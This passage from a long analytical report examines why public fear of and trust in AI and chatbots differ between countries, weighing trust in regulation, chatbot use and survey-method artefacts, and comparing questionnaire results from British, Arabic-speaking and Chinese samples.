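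In the OECD's regression, the belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the best predictor of optimism. General trust in the national government was a weaker predictor. This gives the theory some support, since it suggests that people's views on regulation don't only reflect their politics. But the correlation is across individuals, and as with knowledge of AI, the pattern between countries may be different.

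Some people may also be reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger or on an online form. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the six countries Gillespie and colleagues name for high confidence in government, alongside Norway, Singapore and India. If people in some of these places overstate their trust but answer honestly about nervousness, the surveys will understate the link between trust and calm. If they also feel they ought to sound positive about AI because their government promotes it, the surveys will overstate the link. Neither Pew nor Ipsos measured these effects, so their sizes are unknown.

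### What would tell these explanations apart

The most useful study would be a panel that interviews the same people several times. If trust comes first, people who lose confidence in the regulator this year should be more nervous next year than they otherwise would have been. If feelings come first, people who become more nervous this year should have less confidence in the regulator next year. Elections would also help test the theory, because a change of government quickly alters partisans' trust without changing the chatbots. If Democrats' trust in American regulation rose sharply after a Democratic victory but their nervousness didn't change, that would be evidence against the theory.

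The panel should also ask about general trust in government and about an unrelated technology, to see whether trust in AI regulation explains anything beyond these. Where people may be reluctant to criticise the government, researchers can use a list experiment. Respondents see a list of statements and say only how many they agree with. Half of them, chosen at random, get a list with one extra statement, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with that statement, without anyone having to give their view of it directly.

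An experiment could test cause and effect more directly by giving a random half of the respondents accurate information about how their country checks AI systems, then asking everybody how nervous they are. The Melbourne survey included a similar but much weaker question, which asked people whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system if, for example, someone monitored its accuracy or an independent body vouched for it. On average 83% agreed, but few people would probably say that monitoring would make them trust a system less. The question also measured trust, not nervousness, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think that more trust means less fear.

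None of the polls discussed here ran such an experiment or tracked the same people's answers to both questions over time. Pew came closest in the United States, where its respondents belong to a standing panel. But it asked about trust in March 2025 and about concern in June, and it says it could not directly compare the two samples.

The Melbourne team repeated its survey with fresh samples in 17 countries. On average, people there gave the adequacy of current AI laws the same rating in 2024 as in 2022, but they saw greater risks from AI. Something other than a loss of faith in the law must have made them more worried.

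## The view that using language models lowers fear and builds trust

People who have never used a chatbot know it only from what others say, and much of that is frightening. On this view, fear of language models comes mostly from these second-hand stories. Someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite a letter or plan a week's meals finds it useful for some things and wrong about others, and starts to judge it as they would a search engine. People should therefore become calmer as they use language models, and countries with many users should be calmer than countries with few.

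One advantage of this view is that use, unlike national income, can change quickly enough to explain sudden swings in opinion. The share of American adults who have tried one of the main AI tools has risen from half in November 2024 to 72%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, hypothesizes that people with more experience of ChatGPT will be less concerned about AI applications, more supportive of AI's further development, and more likely to believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. The hypothesis drew on work by Horowitz and colleagues, who had found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, though not autonomous weapons.

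### What British users think of chatbots

Enock and Margetts (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, provide the most detailed British evidence in *Large Language Models in the UK*. They surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. Unlike most of the big polls, theirs was about language models, which they called "AI chatbots". They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others as examples and asked people not to count voice assistants such as Siri.

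In the sample, 93% of people had used a chatbot, and 73% of those used one at least weekly. Among weekly users, 64% very often used chatbots for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts. Fewer used them socially, but 31% at least occasionally asked for personal or emotional support, 25% had what the questionnaire called deep and meaningful conversations, and 14% did role-play. Younger people were more likely to use chatbots in all these ways, and people with degrees were more likely to use them for practical tasks.

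Enock and Margetts also measured trust in answers. Each person rated two of six topics, chosen at random, so about 650 people rated each topic.

| Topic | Trust chatbots' information at least "somewhat" | Trust it "very much" | Odds ratio for weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% | 3.4 |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% | 4.2 |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% | 4.5 |
| Health | 67% | 18% | 3.6 |
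| Elections | 63% | 16% | 3.3 |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% | 3.5 |

The last column gives the odds ratio for weekly users compared with everyone else, holding age, sex, education and political leaning constant. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. With an odds ratio of 4, if half of the others trust chatbots on some topic (odds of 1), 80% of weekly users do (odds of 4). Chatbot use predicted trust far better than any of those four traits did.

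Respondents still trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more than chatbots on every topic except climate change. They trusted chatbots more than social media, newspapers and television on all six topics, including elections. That may reflect a low opinion of the news media as much as a high opinion of chatbots. Trusting chatbots "somewhat" is also not a demanding standard for legal or medical advice.

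Most respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots (77%), and most were worried about the risks (70%), so at least 47% were both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 57.

Weekly users were keener, scoring 19 points higher on that scale than other people of the same age, sex, education and politics. Their odds of being enthusiastic were 6.8 times as high, and their odds of being worried were 0.35 times as high. These ratios and the overall percentages imply that roughly 89% of weekly users and 53% of everyone else were enthusiastic, while roughly 63% of weekly users and 83% of everyone else were worried. Most weekly users were therefore worried too, and they differed from everyone else much more in enthusiasm than in worry.

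### An unusually keen sample

The respondents came from Prolific, an online research panel. They matched the population on age, sex and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. In an Ipsos survey for the BBC published in February 2026, only 58% of people in the UK had ever used a language model and 35% used one weekly. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their usage figures are too high for the country as a whole.

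This probably distorts their headline figures for attitudes too, because weekly users make up about 68% of the sample and are the most enthusiastic group. If weekly users had made up only 35% of the sample, and each group's attitudes had stayed the same, about 66% of respondents would have been enthusiastic and 76% worried. The published figures show more enthusiasm than worry.

That correction is crude, since panel members who rarely use chatbots may differ from other people who rarely use them. An earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Enock and Margetts cite, offers a partial check. In its 2025 wave, 40% of people had used a language model, 63% thought such tools were beneficial and 47% were concerned about them. The 63% is close to the corrected figure for enthusiasm, but the 47% is far below the corrected figure for worry, perhaps partly because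 the questions were different.

### People who use AI without trusting it

In the Oxford survey, people who used AI tended to trust it more. But in the 2026 Ipsos poll, an average of 63% across countries said they used AI tools even though they didn't always trust them. Agreement was highest in China (79%) and Indonesia (76%), compared with 50% in Britain and 49% in the United States. Ipsos suspects that people use the tools anyway because they are afraid of missing out or becoming irrelevant.

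The low American figure doesn't mean that American users are more trusting, because people who don't use AI tools can't agree with the statement. Pew's 2026 survey found that 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. The two polls asked different questions, but if about half of Americans use these tools and about half of Americans use them without always trusting them, nearly all American users have some doubts.

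Ipsos also asked whether people trusted AI tools enough not to check their work. On average 31% did, ranging from 63% in India and 52% in China to 15% in Germany and Canada. In China, at least 31% must have agreed with both statements, which sounds contradictory. They may have meant that they don't always trust AI but don't check it on routine jobs. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster gives them.

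Many people handle their doubts about AI answers by checking them. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 50% of people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them, and many verified the answers, especially on health or politics. Two thirds of the Oxford sample trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health, and quite a few of those people may also check the answers elsewhere before acting.

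### Why users might like AI more than non-users do

Three things could explain why people who use chatbots think better of them. Using a chatbot may improve people's opinion of it, as this view claims. People who already like AI may be quicker to start using chatbots and less likely to give them up. Or some other factor, such as being young or having an office job, may lead people both to use chatbots and to think well of them.

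Surveys taken at a single moment can't easily separate these explanations, because the correlation between trust and use would look the same whichever came first. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, those whose trust was one standard deviation above average used AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often, after controls for age, education, employment and other traits. The researchers used trust to predict use, whereas Enock and Margetts did the reverse, but both analyses rest on a correlation.

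Some evidence supports the idea that people who view AI favourably use language models more. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that people who thought well of AI in general were more likely to see ChatGPT as a learning tool or personal assistant, while those who thought badly of AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. People may therefore apply opinions they formed before trying a chatbot to the chatbot itself, although their opinion of ChatGPT may also affect what they think of AI.

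Most Americans who don't use chatbots are 50 or over, but age doesn't explain the link between use and approval in the Oxford data, where older people used chatbots less and yet were slightly less worried about them. Enock and Margetts also controlled for sex, education and politics, so those traits can't explain the link either. They didn't control for occupation, and people whose employers provide a chatbot and praise it might well use it more and like it more.

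The way researchers measure trust can also inflate the gap between users and non-users. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 Americans in mid-2024 with a trust scale running from 6 to 30. The average score was 14.6 among the 521 people who had used a language model and 7.4 among the 479 who had not. But one of the scale's six statements is about spending plenty of time on prompts, and another is about relying on language models at work. People who have never used a language model can't sensibly agree with those, so a large gap was almost guaranteed.

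### Randomised trials

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not is the best way to test whether use changes their attitudes, but few researchers have done so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% were surveys, 12% were survey experiments, and only 16 studies focused on generative AI.

In the larger of two relevant trials, *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. Everyone did three work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked all of them about AI.

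Haslberger and colleagues predicted, before collecting data, that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, people in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to think their own jobs were at risk. They were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and less supportive of government limits on it.

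This trial is the strongest evidence that use lowers fear, because it assigned people to groups at random. However, everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account, at a time when most people had never used generative AI. The trial can't show how people whose fears are supposed to come from second-hand stories would have reacted, because most of them had never signed up. Participants also answered the questions in the same session, which took about 28 minutes, and may have felt differently a month later.

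Haslberger and colleagues also found that people who had used ChatGPT became more supportive of progressive social policies. They suggest that these people expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others would lose out. If so, using ChatGPT may make people less worried about their own prospects but no less worried about everyone else's. Many national polls measure something closer to the second worry.

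*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that tested whether a calming effect from using a chatbot extends beyond that chatbot. The trial involved 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others did not. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot, and they enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical and realistic about what it could do.

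The view predicts that combination, but participants became less afraid of AI only in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. If participants were split evenly, each group had only about 110 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. It may therefore have missed small effects on views of AI in general. The result is at least consistent with responses to the five-item questionnaire, on which people tend to report less fear of the model they use most than of language models in general.

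### What happens after the first few weeks

One session with a chatbot is not much experience, and trust can fall with longer use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students used GitHub Copilot, an AI system that suggests code. More of them reported increased trust right after first using it, and more reported decreased trust after extended use. The difference between the two times was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.03). Students who had used Copilot before did not differ significantly from those who hadn't.

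Trust can also rise in one respect and fall in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned participants three times and found that they became more confident that AI could solve tasks reliably but more cautious about the safety of their data. A survey with a single question about trust would miss this and might find no change.

Seeing AI make errors seems to make people more selective about when they use it, without making them stop using it. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) covers school students who used the chatbot in class and encountered hallucinations, or confident but false answers. In interviews, many said they now used AI only on subjects they knew well enough to check the answers. Students who liked AI were about as likely to be anxious about it as those who didn't.

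None of these studies shows what use alone does, because other things changed at the same time. For example, *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) measured trust among employees of a state transport department before and after eight weeks with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The employees also received training during those weeks, so any change in trust could have come from the training or from using the assistant. Longer use can also turn into problematic reliance, which researchers have measured in British and Arab samples, so experienced users are not necessarily good judges of when to trust a chatbot.

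### People who know less about AI are often keener on it

The view assumes that people will like AI more as they get to know it, and most people seem to share that assumption. In an online sample of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

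According to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, both groups were wrong. They tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and compared the scores with how open the same people were to using it. The correlations below are calculated from their published test statistics.

| People | What the researchers compared with test scores | Correlation |
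|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people, representative US sample | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online panel members | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| The same 1,000 | Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.11 |

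The last two rows come from the same people. Those who knew less about AI were more open to it and more afraid of it, and they thought it was less capable. Tully and colleagues explain the openness by awe. When AI does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny, people who don't know how it works are more likely to find it magical than people who know it is matching patterns.

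This explanation implies that the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on using it should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In a further study of 1,006 people, the link reversed for those tasks. People who knew less were keener on using AI for tasks that call for distinctly human qualities, such as feelings or humour, but people who knew more were keener on using it for tasks that call for logic or calculation.

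Careless answering could produce some of the same results. People who click through a survey without reading it will do badly on a test and often choose answers near the middle of a rating scale. If most attentive people prefer a human to judge a joke and a machine to do a sum, careless ones will look unusually keen on AI for the joke and unusually wary of it for the sum. The researchers partly guarded against this. In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check, but the finding remained significant when they were excluded.

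Tully and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries. They compared 27 countries using Ipsos data from late 2021 and an index of AI talent, which covers measures such as job titles, coursework and online programming activity. Each doubling of a country's talent score was associated with answers about 6 percentage points less favourable to AI, or about 4 points after controlling for human development. But the index measures how many specialists a country has, which may be a poor measure of what the general public knows, and the poll was conducted a year before ChatGPT's release.

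In the Chinese survey, by contrast, higher self-rated knowledge of AI was very strongly linked to greater trust in generative AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.69. People who rate themselves highly may know more, but they may also just be confident or enthusiastic. The Pew finding that people who have heard a lot about AI are often more excited about it also relies on self-reports, so it doesn't contradict Tully and colleagues.

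### How far use could explain national differences

The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much differences in use could affect attitudes across countries. Worry was about 20 points lower among weekly users than among everyone else, and enthusiasm was about 35 points higher. On the generous assumption that use caused the whole difference, a country where the share of weekly users was 50 points higher than in another would have about 10 points less worry and 18 points more enthusiasm.

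The gaps between countries are much wider. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, nervousness about AI products was 37 points higher in Canada than in Israel, and excitement was 43 points higher in India than in Australia. Even on the generous assumption, use could explain at most about a quarter of the gap in nervousness and two fifths of the gap in excitement, and the trials suggest that its effect on views of AI in general is smaller. The claim that use lowers fear also fits India poorly. Most Indian employees in the Melbourne study regularly used AI at work, yet Indians were almost as nervous as Australians.

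The same estimate helps explain why Americans haven't become calmer as more of them have tried AI. The share who had used a major AI tool rose by 22 points after November 2024. If weekly use had risen as much, worry would have fallen by only about 4 points, and a few months of bad news about AI could easily offset that drop. Pew found little change in Americans' concern between 2025 and 2026.

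## The view that survey methods produce much of the difference

Income, trust and use each leave much of the gap between countries unexplained. A sceptic would say that part of what remains comes from how the surveys were done rather than from differences of opinion. Pollsters reach different kinds of people in different countries and word their questions differently, and some people agree with statements more readily than others. Readers of the polls may therefore mistake these effects for differences in national character.

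India ranks near the bottom for concern in Pew's survey but near the top for nervousness in the Ipsos poll, so the effect of survey methods could be large.

### India and Brazil in two polls

Pew and Ipsos both asked about AI, not about language models.

| Country | Pew 2025: mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer | Ipsos 2026: nervous | Ipsos 2026: excited |
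|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 63% | 79% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 41% | 52% |

The two Indian results are mostly compatible. Someone with mixed feelings can agree with both Ipsos statements, and so count as nervous in that survey, but will probably choose Pew's middle answer and not count as "more concerned than excited".

Pew's answers can be converted into the Ipsos format by leaving out people who gave no answer and counting those who were equally concerned and excited as both. On that basis, 78% of Indians were concerned and 74% were excited, compared with 63% and 79% in the Ipsos poll. The conversion is crude, since someone can be equally concerned and excited without feeling much of either, but it removes most of the apparent contradiction between the polls.

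In Brazil, the conversion works for excitement (49%, against 52% in the Ipsos poll) but fails badly for fear. It gives 89% of Brazilians as concerned, while only 41% told Ipsos they were nervous. Even the share who were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, 48%, is higher than that. Brazil looks three times as worried as South Korea in Pew's survey (48% against 16%) but about equally worried in the Ipsos poll (41% against 40%).

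Several things could explain this. People can be concerned about what AI will do to schools or elections without feeling nervous about AI products, and the Portuguese words may differ in strength more than the English ones do. Pew also interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos polls mostly online. The published figures don't show how much each matters.

### Forced choices and middle answers

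Gallup found a problem with forced choices when it tested questions for a survey that it is running with Microsoft and plans to conduct in more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. One draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many refused to pick one, including an Indian participant who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others were worried for young workers but not for themselves. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry.

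The interviews also suggest that people's idea of "AI" has narrowed. Participants mostly took the word to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI tools "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now describes AI by its common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. Gallup's results therefore probably reflect opinions of language models more closely than Pew's do, though 48 interviews is a small sample.

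American polls show how much a middle option matters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys. Pew and Gallup offered a middle option, and in each survey only 9% chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% said more good while 55% said more harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

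A preference for middle answers could distort comparisons between countries if it is stronger in some than in others. In Pew's 2025 data, the share who chose "equally" ranged from 34% in Israel to 61% in South Korea, so South Korea's record low for concern might only reflect this preference. Among people who took a side, however, 42% were concerned in South Korea and Israel, compared with 83% in the United States, Canada and Brazil. South Korea still ranks lowest, now tied with Israel, and its gap with the United States is wider.

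### People whom online panels miss

In India, Ipsos and Pew surveyed largely different populations. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the top class in a system that Indian marketers use to sort households. Ipsos says that its Indian results reflect a higher social class and a more urban view. More than 80% of its respondents said they understood what AI is. In Pew's face-to-face survey a year earlier, 46% of Indian adults had heard at least a little about AI.

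Weighting doesn't solve this. In 2020 and 2021, political scientists ran nine surveys in six Latin American countries, including Brazil, through a well-regarded commercial online panel. On average, the samples missed census figures and other reliable benchmarks by almost nine percentage points, and they contained too many affluent people. Weighting by sex, age, education and region made no significant difference. Some of the panels had nobody in the lowest education group, which weighting cannot correct. About a third of people in the average Latin American country were not using the internet.

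People who are often online also tend to be less worried about AI. In Greece, 20% of those who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often, according to Poushter and colleagues. Greece's overall figure of 47% implies that roughly one adult in six was online almost constantly. If half of a Greek panel were, and the two groups answered as they did for Pew, about 36% would be mainly concerned, which is 11 points lower because of the panel's makeup alone.

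The error is likely to be larger in poorer countries because more people there are offline, so online polls probably exaggerate how keen these countries are on AI compared with richer ones. But online polling doesn't explain the whole difference. Pew doesn't rely on online panels in poorer countries, and Lippert still reports more concern in high-income countries.

### People who have no opinion to give

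India's 19% for concern is a share of all adults, including the 26% who gave no answer. Among those who answered, the figure is seven points higher, at 26%, but this moves India only from second-lowest to third-lowest for concern, just above Israel.

As in Kenya, many people in India gave an opinion without knowing the subject. 54% of Indian adults did not say they had heard of AI, but only 26% declined to say how it made them feel, so at least 28% reported a feeling about AI without saying they had heard of it. Gallup avoids this by asking the attitude questions only of people who are aware of AI.

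People are also less likely to skip a question online than when an interviewer asks it. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* describes experiments in the United States and Australia with questions about foreign leaders and China. A random half of the respondents could say they had never heard of the leader or were not sure. When Americans rated India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, that option lowered the share with "some confidence" by 14 points and the share with "not too much confidence" by 17. The shares choosing the two strongest answers barely changed. People without an opinion had apparently been choosing the mild answers.

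On Pew's AI question, people who would otherwise give no answer can most easily choose "equally concerned and excited". If the Indians who gave no answer had instead filled in an online form and all chosen that option, its share would have been 65% rather than 39%. However, the experiments also showed that an extra option seldom changed how countries compared. Confidence in Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, ranged from 76% in the Netherlands to 16% in Argentina, so an 11-point shift in the American figure made little difference to the comparison.

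### People who agree with everything

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether chatbots share the tendency. YouGov concluded from two experiments on question wording that the effect can be serious. Critics of agree-or-disagree questions argue that it is strongest among people who know little about the topic or have no firm view.

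Acquiescence can affect comparisons between countries because it is more common in some than in others. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) cites a mail survey in 26 countries by the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing, who found that people in more hierarchical and group-minded societies agreed more readily. Posten (2022), in *Who's a yea-sayer*, reanalysed large cross-country surveys and found that people who habitually trust others agree more with statements on many different subjects.

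Posten's result is relevant to the theory that trust explains attitudes to AI. In the Ipsos data, trust in government was associated with more excitement about AI, but outside the English-speaking countries it was also associated with more nervousness, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Both associations would appear if trusting people agreed with more of the statements Ipsos showed them, regardless of content.

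In countries where acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says) is common, more people should agree with both favourable and unfavourable statements. A high total for the shares who are excited and nervous is therefore a rough sign of acquiescence. Subtracting one share from the other removes the effect if acquiescence raises both by about the same amount. The Ipsos figures below are from 2025, except Brazil's, which are from 2026. The Pew column is the share mainly excited minus the share mainly concerned.

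| Country | Ipsos: excited plus nervous | Ipsos: excited minus nervous | Pew 2025: excited minus concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 130 | 0 | −3 |
| Indonesia | 123 | +37 | −18 |
| South Korea | 109 | +29 | +6 |
| Australia | 107 | −27 | −36 |
| United States | 102 | −26 | −40 |
| Canada | 95 | −33 | −36 |
| Brazil | 93 | +11 | −38 |
| Poland | 89 | +9 | −22 |
| Japan | 75 | +17 | −12 |

Acquiescence would produce high totals like India's and Indonesia's, and Japan's low total suggests the opposite habit. A high total isn't proof, because people can sincerely be both excited and nervous. But if Indians agree with any statement 10 points more readily than Australians do, correcting for that would put nervousness at 55% in India, compared with 67% in Australia, so the two countries would no longer be nearly tied. Indians would still be more excited, but the gap would shrink by 10 points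 to 15.

Subtracting also brings the two pollsters' results closer together. Across these nine countries, the correlation between the Ipsos share who are nervous and the Pew share who are mainly concerned is only about 0.4, while the correlation between the last two columns of the table is about 0.7, with Brazil still the worst fit. Nine countries are too few for either number to be precise. Subtracting also makes the Ipsos measure more like Pew's question, so not all of the improvement comes from removing acquiescence.

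### When average scores can be compared

Psychologists have a formal test for whether a questionnaire works the same way in two countries, which they call measurement invariance. Talik (2025), in a study of attitudes to AI in Poland, Britain and the United States, treats it as something to establish before comparing countries at all. The test treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = starting point + (loading × attitude) + noise

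A question's loading is how much the answer rises for each one-point rise in the attitude, and its starting point is the answer someone would give if their attitude were zero. Suppose people in two countries are equally afraid of AI, with an average fear of 5, and the loading is 0.8 in both. If the starting point is 1 in one country and 2 in the other, the average answers are 5 and 6. The second country looks more afraid only because its people agree more easily.

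| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | Whether the attitude has the same structure, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How closely the attitude goes with something else, such as using chatbots |
| Scalar | Also the starting points | Average scores |

Researchers test the levels in order, first fitting the model separately in each country, then forcing the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the starting points as well. If the model fits the answers noticeably worse after a step, that level of invariance fails. Ranking countries by average fear requires the scalar level, which is the hardest to reach.

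The test needs several questions about the same attitude, so it can't be applied to the single questions behind most headlines about AI, including those asked by Pew and Ipsos. It can be applied to the five-item questionnaire that psychologists gave in Britain, the Arab world and China. But passing the test doesn't rule out acquiescence. If acquiescence raises agreement with every fear question by a similar amount in one country, it will usually show up in the model as more fear.

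Full scalar invariance is rare in surveys of many countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers political attitudes in 155 countries, notes that earlier tests had repeatedly rejected it for similar attitudes. Different survey programmes placed the same country's population up to 1.04 standard deviations apart, while consecutive waves of one programme differed by 0.02 to 0.13 on average. The first figure is a maximum and the others are averages. Even so, for AI polls, a change between two Ipsos polls is much better evidence of a real difference in attitudes than a gap between an Ipsos poll and a Pew one.

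Recent work on AI hasn't solved the problem. *Conditional Values* (2026) analysed attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, then repeated the analysis using only the parts of the data with enough answers in every country. The results hardly changed (the estimates correlated at 0.99), but the paper says this does not show that the questions worked the same way in every language.

### Rankings that survive a change of pollster

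The errors measured so far are mostly around 10 to 17 points. Some gaps between countries are much larger, even when one pollster asks everyone the same question. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, by Rice and Wu, analysed an earlier Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% to 85%. Acquiescence and missing answers could account for part of this range, but their effects would have to be implausibly large to account for all of it.

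Agreement between pollsters is even better evidence, because different methods are unlikely to err in the same direction. In the Ipsos poll, people in English-speaking countries were more nervous than people in the larger EU countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the same pattern in all 17 areas YouGov asked about in August 2025. Pew's data also show this pattern on average, with 46% mainly concerned in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, compared with 36% in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, though Italy remains the exception.

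American pessimism also holds across surveys, since all five that Roser compared had more negative answers than positive ones. South Korea and Japan likewise ranked low for fear in both the Pew and Ipsos polls. Gallup's separate yes-or-no questions lead to a similar conclusion about rich Western countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that Gallup described a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

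India's and Brazil's rankings for fear of AI differ between the Pew and Ipsos polls. Indians are less negative about AI than Australians in both polls once excitement is taken into account, but whether they are unusually nervous depends on the pollster. Rankings of trust in national governments to regulate AI are just as inconsistent, with little agreement between the two pollsters.

The overall mood also differs between surveys. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings almost everywhere, whereas Pew found more people mainly concerned than mainly excited in 23 of 25 countries.

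## The same five questions asked in Britain, the Arab world and China

The Pew and Ipsos results are hard to reconcile because the two organisations asked different kinds of people different questions. A group of psychologists and computer scientists, led from Britain and Qatar, tried a more direct comparison by asking people in Britain, Arabic speakers and people in China to rate the same five statements about language models on the same scale.

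The samples are small and none represents a country, so they can't show which public is most afraid. But the Arabic and Chinese studies give results for each question, so readers can see what goes into a "fear" score and whether people who fear AI also fear language models.

### The five statements

The statements come from a questionnaire called Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (ATAI), which Sindermann, Sha and colleagues introduced in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote it in German, during a debate in the German media about whether AI would take people's jobs or harm humankind, and translated it into Chinese and English. People rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree):

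1. I fear artificial intelligence.
2. I trust artificial intelligence.
3. Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind.
4. Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind.
5. Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses.

The ratings for trust and benefit add up to an acceptance score from 0 to 20. The other three ratings add up to a fear score from 0 to 30, so expecting job losses raises the score as much as being afraid does.

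In *Developing and Validating the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, Liebherr, Almourad and colleagues (2025) reworded the questionnaire to make two versions about language models. In AT-GLLM, people rate statements such as "I trust them" about language models in general. In AT-PLLM, they also rate statements such as "I trust it" about the one model they use most, such as ChatGPT.

Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues translated both versions into Arabic in *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (2025). AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues translated both into Chinese in *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*. For the Arabic version, one bilingual researcher translated the statements, another refined them, and an academic who had never seen the original translated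 them back into English so the team could check for changes in meaning. The team then tried the questionnaire on 37 people and adjusted some wording.

Both surveys opened with a short explanation of language models. The Chinese survey named ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude, Bing Chat and Ernie Bot, so its respondents had a much clearer idea of what they were rating than Pew's respondents did.

### Who answered

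The British sample consisted of 526 adults aged 18 to 45. The Arabic sample had 249 people with an average age of 28, and about half of them held or were studying for a postgraduate degree. Barajeeh and colleagues recruited the Arabic sample on Prolific, the panel also used for the Oxford survey of British chatbot users. From an initial 304 people, they dropped those who failed attention checks, took part more than once, were not of Arab ethnicity or never used a language model. Their screening rules don't cover where people lived, so "the Arab world" here means Arabic speakers of Arab ethnicity who belong to an international research panel.

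AlShakhsi and colleagues recruited the Chinese sample through two online survey platforms. It had 576 people aged 18 to 60, all living in China. Participants had to have used at least one language model. Their median frequency of use was 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, so many of them were regular users.

All three are validation studies, designed to test whether the questionnaire works rather than to measure national opinion. A validation needs a few hundred attentive people with varied views, but they don't have to be representative of the population, and the averages are more or less a by-product.

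### What Arabic speakers and people in China answered

| Language models in general | Arabic speakers | People in China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust them | 5.90 | 7.46 | −1.56 |
| They will benefit humankind | 7.04 | 7.84 | −0.80 |
| I fear them | 2.68 | 1.80 | +0.88 |
| They will destroy humankind | 3.27 | 1.33 | +1.94 |
| They will cause many job losses | 6.78 | 3.93 | +2.85 |
| Acceptance (0 to 20) | 12.94 | 15.30 | −2.36 |
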